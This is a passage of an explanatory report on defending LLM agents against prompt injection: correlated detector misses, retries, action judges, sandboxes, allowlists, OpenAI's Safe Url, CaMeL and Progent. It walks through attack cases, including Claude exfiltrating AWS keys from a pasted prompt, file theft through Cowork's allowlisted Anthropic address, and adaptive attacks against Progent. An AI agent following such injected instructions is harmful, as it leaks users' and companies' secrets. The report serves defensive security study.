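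Alotaibi and Ahmed write the same calculation with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when misses are unrelated and 1 when the two detectors miss exactly the same attacks:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each detector misses. When both are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × *ρ*.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Correlation | Attacks that pass both, out of 1,000 |
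|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 80 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of another layer without removing it. B lowers the number of successful attacks as long as it catches some that A misses. The company has to decide whether catching those extra attacks is worth the cost of B.

Biswas found no sign that the attacks that pass a detector are mostly weak ones that the assistant would ignore anyway. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught. Nobody had revised these attacks in response to the detectors' results. Revision can weaken an attack. Ma and colleagues' attacker hijacked the agent less often when it concentrated on getting past PIGuard.

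### Why detectors miss the same attacks

One cause is that developers are likely to train their detectors on many of the same examples, because good collections of real injections are scarce. An attack that looks unlike those examples may get past several products. Similar designs, like those of PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, add to the problem.

Even detectors that work in entirely different ways can lack the same information, such as whether a manager or a stranger sent the message about the new employee.

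Some attacks are also harder to stop than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated jailbreak attack three times on a model with no safeguards. The attack tended to succeed on the same harmful requests each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. They then attacked seven safeguards separately and found that none of the 21 pairs had a correlation measurably higher than 0.62. Among the pairs without the strongest safeguard, 71% of the correlation disappeared once they allowed for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. That part of the overlap comes from the model and the requests, so a safeguard with a different design may not remove it.

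These causes operate even if nobody is trying to exploit them. An attacker who searches for texts that pass both detectors increases the overlap further. In the invented example with unrelated misses, 10 texts in 1,000 pass both. An attacker with private copies of the detectors can test all 1,000 and send one of those 10. If the company's detectors behave like the copies, that email will pass, even though the average text has a 1% chance.

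### Measured overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October 2026, measures how often filters on an agent's actions miss the same cases. These filters check what the agent is about to do, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, rather than what it has read. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. It compared five filters, made up of one set of 174 fixed patterns and four language models acting as judges.

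| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Expected if misses were unrelated | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges each missed 59 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. Adding the second judge therefore halved the number of misses. If their misses had been unrelated, it would have cut the number by about 90%. Adding the fixed patterns to a judge cut misses to about an eighth, close to the result expected if the misses were unrelated, even though the patterns alone missed more actions than the second judge did.

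The paper expresses these results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(typical share missed by one)

The typical share is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they equalled about 1.3 independent layers, and the second judge added only about a third of a layer. Fixed patterns and a judge together equalled about 2.1 layers.

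Using models from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, similar to pairs of Anthropic's Claude models. One judge, listed in the researcher's records as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, seemed to add more, but it referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Counting them as misses also removes about half of the judge's apparent advantage in a pair. The 9.8% figure is more appropriate for a company without enough reviewers.

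The good result for fixed patterns has limits. Only seven actions in the table got past both the patterns and the judge, too few to establish that the patterns' misses are independent of the judge's. The patterns also had an advantage on two of the three collections of test actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other. On the third, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so they would not help much there even if their misses were unrelated to the judge's.

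Nobody revised the actions to evade the filters, either. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and one who controls the action's text can also try to mislead the judges. The paper therefore warns against treating a value near two layers as protection from an attack aimed at what both filters miss.

### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks of defences, using jailbreaks on a small, old model, whereas Nasr and colleagues did not test two detectors in series. The table compares the attack success rate for each stack with the rate for its strongest defence. It also gives a predicted rate for the stack, which counts only the requests on which every defence failed when tested alone.

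| Stack | Strongest member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Stack attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual-token filter and altered-copies check | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the strongest | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The altered-copies check runs several slightly misspelled versions of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. Putting an unusual-token filter in front of it had no measurable benefit. The other three pairs that were attacked also did no better than the stronger defence in each pair alone.

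Six safeguards together reduced attack success from 65% to 57%. The expected rate, based on the separate tests, was 47%, so the reduction was less than half of what was expected. Part of the shortfall may come from chance failures of the attacker's search. In the prediction, the whole stack counts as safe against a request if the attacker failed on it in any of the six separate tests, even by chance.

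With all seven, the difference between the strongest safeguard's 3% and the stack's 2% is well within the range of chance.

How much a layer helps depends on the attacker. Another of the seven safeguards, for example, measures how predictable a prompt is to a language model. It blocked every prompt that ended in a particular string of gibberish, but none of the 100 prompts that the attacker had built from fluent sentences. This filter would help a company that receives many copied gibberish attacks, but it would not slow down an attacker who writes in plain English.

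### Retries

Few attackers stop after one email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, this gives the earlier figure of 63% over 100 attempts.

The next table applies this to the two invented detectors. For the last column, we also assume that security staff notice 5% of failed attempts, another invented figure, and then block the attacker. Each attempt then succeeds, fails and is noticed, or fails unnoticed, in which case the attacker can try again. The chance of succeeding before anyone notices is *p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

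| Defence | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 | Success before staff notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 69% |
| A and B, with B missing 80% of A's misses | 8% | 81% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| A and B, with unrelated misses | 1% | 18% | 63% | 17% |

These figures give the best argument for layering. Adding a second detector raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 10 to 100 if the two detectors' misses are unrelated, but only to 12.5 if they mostly miss the same attacks. An attacker who can try indefinitely will still get through, but the extra attempts help a company that checks its logs and acts on them.

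Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Resending the same email usually adds little, because a detector that blocked it once will probably block it again. But an attacker who learns from each failure may improve with every attempt. Once an attacker has found a flaw that doesn't vary between emails, such as EchoLeak's route through an approved service, later attempts can succeed almost every time.

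Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured the effect of repeated attempts on recent models. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios, revising its approach after each response for up to 15 rounds. The defending model treated every round as a new conversation, so it had no record of the earlier attempts.

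The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success. Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the increase if the first-round rate was close to 1%, but not if it was close to zero. A one-round test would have made these models look almost immune, which matters more to an operator than the cause of the increase.

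Three different attacker models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them produced alone. A company that tests its stack with only one automated attacker could miss many attacks that would work.

The defending models had different weaknesses. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, which Jain and colleagues treat as no real difference. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The published transcripts work out to only 15 per model in each scenario, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. It suggests that each model might sometimes stop attacks that the other misses. However, the benchmark did not put the models in series, and the action judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* overlapped heavily even when they came from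 different companies.

### What each layer costs

False positives accumulate as detectors are added. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Five such detectors flag 4.9%, and ten flag 9.6%. In the earlier example, an agent that reads 50 harmless sentences per task had a 40% chance of losing at least one to a single detector. With two detectors, the chance rises to 63%. When attacks are rare, nearly all of the additional alerts are false.

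The combined false positive rate is lower when the detectors wrongly flag some of the same texts. If they wrongly flag exactly the same texts, the rate stays at 1%. So a second detector that resembles the first adds few false positives but also stops few extra attacks, and both numbers tend to rise as the detectors differ more.

A company can avoid the extra false positives by blocking a text only when both detectors flag it. If the detectors' errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.01%. But an attack then needs to fool only one detector, so two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 19%. This can suit a busy mailbox where blocking a real invoice does more harm than missing the occasional crude attack.

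Layers can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and the changes caused new refusals. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. An operator who added up each product's published false positive rate would not have predicted these results.

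The delay that several layers add depends on whether they can run at the same time. Two detectors that examine the same text can, so the user waits only for the slower one. A filter that rewrites text has to finish before the next filter can check the result. A check on the agent's actions cannot start until the agent has chosen an action.

Every added layer is also more software to secure and update. It may hold copies of private mail or the keys to other services, as the LiteLLM gateway did, and a filter built on a language model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. Updates may also change how the filter behaves. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. On the same task, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged four. In another part of the test,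 for 50 of 112 batches, the provider supplied a different model version from the one intended. A company would have to test its stack again after such a change.

### Choosing a layer to add

A filter's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other defences. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a test that started with three of the four judges, added another filter, and counted the dangerous actions that only the new filter stopped. The table adds up the counts from all four possible groups of three judges, so the same action can count more than once. Referrals to a human count as misses.

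| Added filter | Dangerous actions it misses alone | Additional actions it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 13.9% | 86 |
| Fixed patterns plus extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules made the fixed patterns more accurate but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already stopped every action the new rules caught. The list of 50 patterns was a very bad filter on its own, but it stopped a few actions that all three judges missed. The fixed patterns added about four times as much to the stack as a fourth judge with a similar miss rate.

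A small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* shows how a different kind of filter can help against an attacker who has adapted to one layer. One of the firewall's detectors looks for a sudden change of writing style within a text. The developers evaded it by removing the harmless text around an injection, which left too little writing to compare. The shorter texts still contained crude orders, so other detectors caught them. An attacker who also reworded the orders would probably have done better, because the firewall has missed paraphrased injections.

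A useful trial for the company with the email assistant would start with attacks that already get past its current filter, including polite requests like the supplier's. A new detector that catches 95% of a vendor's attack collection may catch hardly any of these. The company would also need to run all its defences together on ordinary mail and count the legitimate messages they block. Testers should then revise their attacks against the old and new filters together, over many rounds.

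## Limits on what the agent can do: Anthropic's sandboxes and network rules

None of the four defences in the LLMail-Inject contest checked where the assistant was sending its email. A company can add that check and also keep files, passwords and network connections out of the agent's reach. These limits reduce what an attacker can gain from a successful injection, even one that goes undetected.

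Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the limits around the company's own agents and several ways they have failed. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely an agent is to go wrong and how much damage it can then do. Better models have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

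### What model-level defences leave over

On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker could adapt and make 100 attempts, the rate was 5–6%. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% success rate would produce at least one success about 10% of the time. Anthropic has released newer models since May 2026, and their rates may differ.

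The rate also depends heavily on the test. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 1.4% after 100 attempts in the browser test described earlier. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 63.0% for the same model after 100 attempts in coding environments. The Opus 4.7 figures therefore may not apply to a company's own mailbox.

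One way to limit the damage is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic later added a classifier that approves safer actions automatically. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as an addition to a sandbox rather than a replacement for one.

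### Three ways to enclose an agent

A sandbox lets a program reach only the files and network addresses its operator has chosen. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so the wording of an email cannot change them. Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat assistant | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer |
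| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer | It can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen, and approved network addresses |

The choice depends partly on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do. A programmer can usually read a command and decide whether it is safe, but most office workers can't, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead of asking them. In Claude Code, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, because the agent can work freely inside it.

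Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine, so a hijacked agent cannot send them out. It gives the machine a separate access token with fewer rights. A hijacked agent can still damage files in the chosen folders, so Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

### A malicious prompt from a trusted user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee would pass an attack on to Claude. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code and asked, "can you run this for me?" Most of the prompt was routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of access keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

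The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the keys in 24 of 25 repeats. This result applies only to that prompt and doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

Anthropic's model-level defences depend on what the user wants, as do AlignmentCheck and the Sanitizer. In this exercise, the user's own request included sending the keys. Anthropic says there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch", and that a human contractor with the same script would also have sent the keys.

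That is true of a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. But sending a file of keys to an unknown address is dangerous whoever asks for it, and a rule against it does not need to know what the user wants. Anthropic identifies two restrictions that would have worked:

- Egress control, a rule on where a system may send data, would have blocked the connection to the outside address.
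- A file boundary would have kept the folder of keys out of Claude's reach, leaving nothing to send.

Either would have been enough here, but using both helps because they fail in different circumstances. The keys are still out of reach if the attacker finds a way to send data through an approved address, and if someone leaves a copy of the keys in the project folder, the network rule still applies.

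The exercise also created an unplanned risk when staff shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, because some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. After someone pointed this out, the team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine can connect only to addresses on an approved list, called an allowlist. The list has to include api.anthropic.com, because Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed how to steal files through it:

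1. The user's folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key, a code that tells Anthropic which customer's account to use. The key belonged to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploaded those files to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's key.
4. Cowork's network proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and allowed the upload.
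5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The rule worked as written, since it allowed traffic to Anthropic and the files went there. But the proxy checked only the address, which is the same for every customer. It didn't check the key, which determined whose account received the files.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Microsoft's approved Teams service had a similar problem in EchoLeak, because it could fetch other addresses. A second firewall with the same allowlist would have allowed both thefts.

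To fix the problem, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy allows a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the access token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request that uses the attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily make this check on its own servers, because only the virtual machine has the information needed to distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

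The token check protects only one address. If a company also approves a file-sharing site, it has to consider whose account an upload would reach. In the inbox example, the assistant must be able to contact the mail server, which will deliver a message to almost anyone, so the rule has to limit the recipients as well as the server.

Anthropic found that the widely used sandboxing software it relied on held up, while the parts it had written itself were more likely to fail. For example, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project folder, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's commands before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read the settings until the user agrees.

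Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements from a 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force. A control of this kind must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Claude Code's trust question failed the first requirement. Cowork's proxy checked the upload, but its rule left out the most important fact.

### OpenAI's Safe Url

An allowlist is awkward for an agent that browses the web, because it would have to cover a huge number of sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check, called Safe Url, which ChatGPT applies to each web address. The check is needed because an address can contain data as well as a destination. In OpenAI's example, a link to a car search also reveals to the search company that the user lives in London.

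Suppose the user asks ChatGPT to help find a used car, and the agent wants to open a review and then that search link.

1. Before the agent opens the review, Safe Url looks for its exact address in an index of public web pages. OpenAI's crawler builds the index without access to any user's conversations.
2. The review's address is in the index, so it existed independently of this conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The agent can open it.
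3. If the search address is not in the index, the agent has to try something else, or ChatGPT shows the user a warning and asks for confirmation.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate. A trusted site can redirect a visitor to another site, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Safe Url should make an attack like Radware's much harder, because no public index would normally contain a web address with an employee's personal details in it. OpenAI says the check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode that Radware attacked. A similar check would probably have caught the image address in EchoLeak.

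OpenAI breaks such attacks down into a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The supplier's email is a source, and Safe Url guards one sink. It doesn't stop an assistant from attaching a contract to an ordinary email, which is a different sink and needs its own check. Safe Url also doesn't ensure that a page's content is true or free of injections.

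In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a researcher who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023 calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice of public pages to open. The researcher suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. He also found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps once lacked an earlier version of the check, so even a good control can fail because a development team hasn't used it.

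### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, which some of AgentDojo's developers published in 2025, controls how information moves through a whole task. One model plans the task without reading any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the number of the supplier's latest invoice to Maria in accounts.

1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the invoice number, looks up Maria's address and sends her the number.
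2. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan one step at a time.
3. For the extraction step, the second model reads the supplier's email and returns an invoice number.
4. The interpreter labels the number with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. Maria's address came from the company's address book and she may see the number, so the message goes out.

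The supplier's email still contains the line asking for the contract, but the planning model never reads it, and the plan has no step that fetches a contract. As with a parameterised query, the command is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. The second model does read the line, and if it is misled, Maria may receive the wrong text instead of an invoice number.

The policies matter more when the user's task depends on something in the email. If the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the supplier's message, the plan does include sending a contract. But the address is labeled as coming from outside the company, so a policy can block the outgoing message or require the employee to confirm the address.

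The CaMeL paper demonstrates that information can still escape indirectly. For example, suppose a plan sends the supplier a reminder only if a confidential budget is above a certain amount. The reminder doesn't contain the budget, but the supplier learns something about it from whether the reminder arrives. Labels that follow only copied data miss this kind of leak.

CaMeL also depends on the user's request being genuine. In Anthropic's exercise, the employee pasted in the attacker's text, so a planning model would have treated stealing the keys as part of the task. To stop this, CaMeL would have needed a policy against sending keys outside the company. Narisetty and colleagues consider labeling a weak point in all the systems they surveyed. In FIDES, a similar system, any text that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted.

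### A small adaptive test of Progent

Most published results for defences like CaMeL and Progent come from tests against fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported testing Progent against an attack tailored to it.

A language model writes Progent's rules on tool calls, and ordinary code enforces them. The model can also relax them during a task if a tool's output seems to justify it. Narisetty and colleagues targeted this step with text that described the malicious action as a harmless, authorised and necessary part of the task, in the hope that the model would permit it.

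The table shows the attack success rate in three AgentDojo environments, averaged over three runs.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack workspace | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which outweighed any success in getting the rules relaxed. The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence.

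The averages also include the office environment, where the agent ignored every injection even without Progent. Leaving it out gives average rates of about 39%, 6% and 4%. In the bank, both attacks had low success rates, but the adaptive attack's rate was 1.8 points higher than the standard one's. Narisetty and colleagues describe that increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points).

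This small test used the first eight user tasks in each environment, one version of the adaptive attack, and Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model that both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. The results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

Other results support this. Progent's developers reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, and Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack did no better than a fixed one against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. But Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only actions Progent already allows, which would not need to change the rules. They plan to test that next.

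### OWASP's 2026 guidance

OWASP published a new list of the ten main risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more access or freedom to act than is safe.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection still ranks first among LLM risks, even though few recorded incidents involve it. The count may be low partly because these attacks are hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that when an injection makes an agent send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

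The list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. OWASP (2026) published his comments on 2 September, when it announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such controls while an agent is running. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security vendor that benefits from this emphasis, says in the same announcement that excessive agency is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident records agree most clearly.

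Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to withhold secrets that Claude doesn't need, run its tools in a sandbox and keep its permissions narrow. It also recommends filtering text by having a small model screen each tool's output before Claude reads it. If the screening model refuses to process a suspicious text, Anthropic advises treating the refusal as a sign of an injection. For the overall design, though, Anthropic says developers should limit the agent's environment first and then work on the model's behaviour.

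### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is that the agent finishes fewer tasks. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent completed 45.2% of the user's tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. In Ma and colleagues' wider comparison, CaMeL reduced utility more than any other defence on four of the five models.

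Suppose a user makes an open-ended request, such as asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list. Progent and DRIFT base their rules or plan on the request, which doesn't mention any particular action, so they often allow only tools that read information. This prevents an injection from making the agent send money, but it also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill on the list. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE was at most 11% for every type of request, including open-ended ones.

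A system can ask the user to approve an action that the rules don't cover. This brings back the problem Anthropic had with Claude Code, where people approved almost everything. It also lets an attacker try to persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

Someone also has to write the policies. A rule for the email assistant might allow contracts to be sent only to people named in them. To enforce it, the company needs to know which files are contracts and keep the list of names up to date. Employees will ask for exceptions if the rule is too strict, but a rule that is too loose may allow the attack it was meant to stop.

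Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Many companies run attack-detection software on employees' computers, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork also stopped working completely when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and now uses the virtual machine only for code the agent runs. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

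Some attacks use only actions that the rules allow. Suppose a company lets its assistant reply to known suppliers and attach files, and a criminal takes over a supplier's email account. The criminal can then send an email with an injection that tells the assistant to attach a contract to its reply. The rules would allow that reply. A rule about contracts could stop it, but someone would have to anticipate the need for one.

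An attacker can also use the assistant to mislead the employee. If the supplier's email makes the assistant report a false bank account in its summary, the assistant has only read mail and written text, but the employee may then make the payment. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this kind of attack. A text filter might remove the false details before the assistant reads them, although a fake account number can look exactly like a real one. The company would do better to check any new account number with the supplier by phone.
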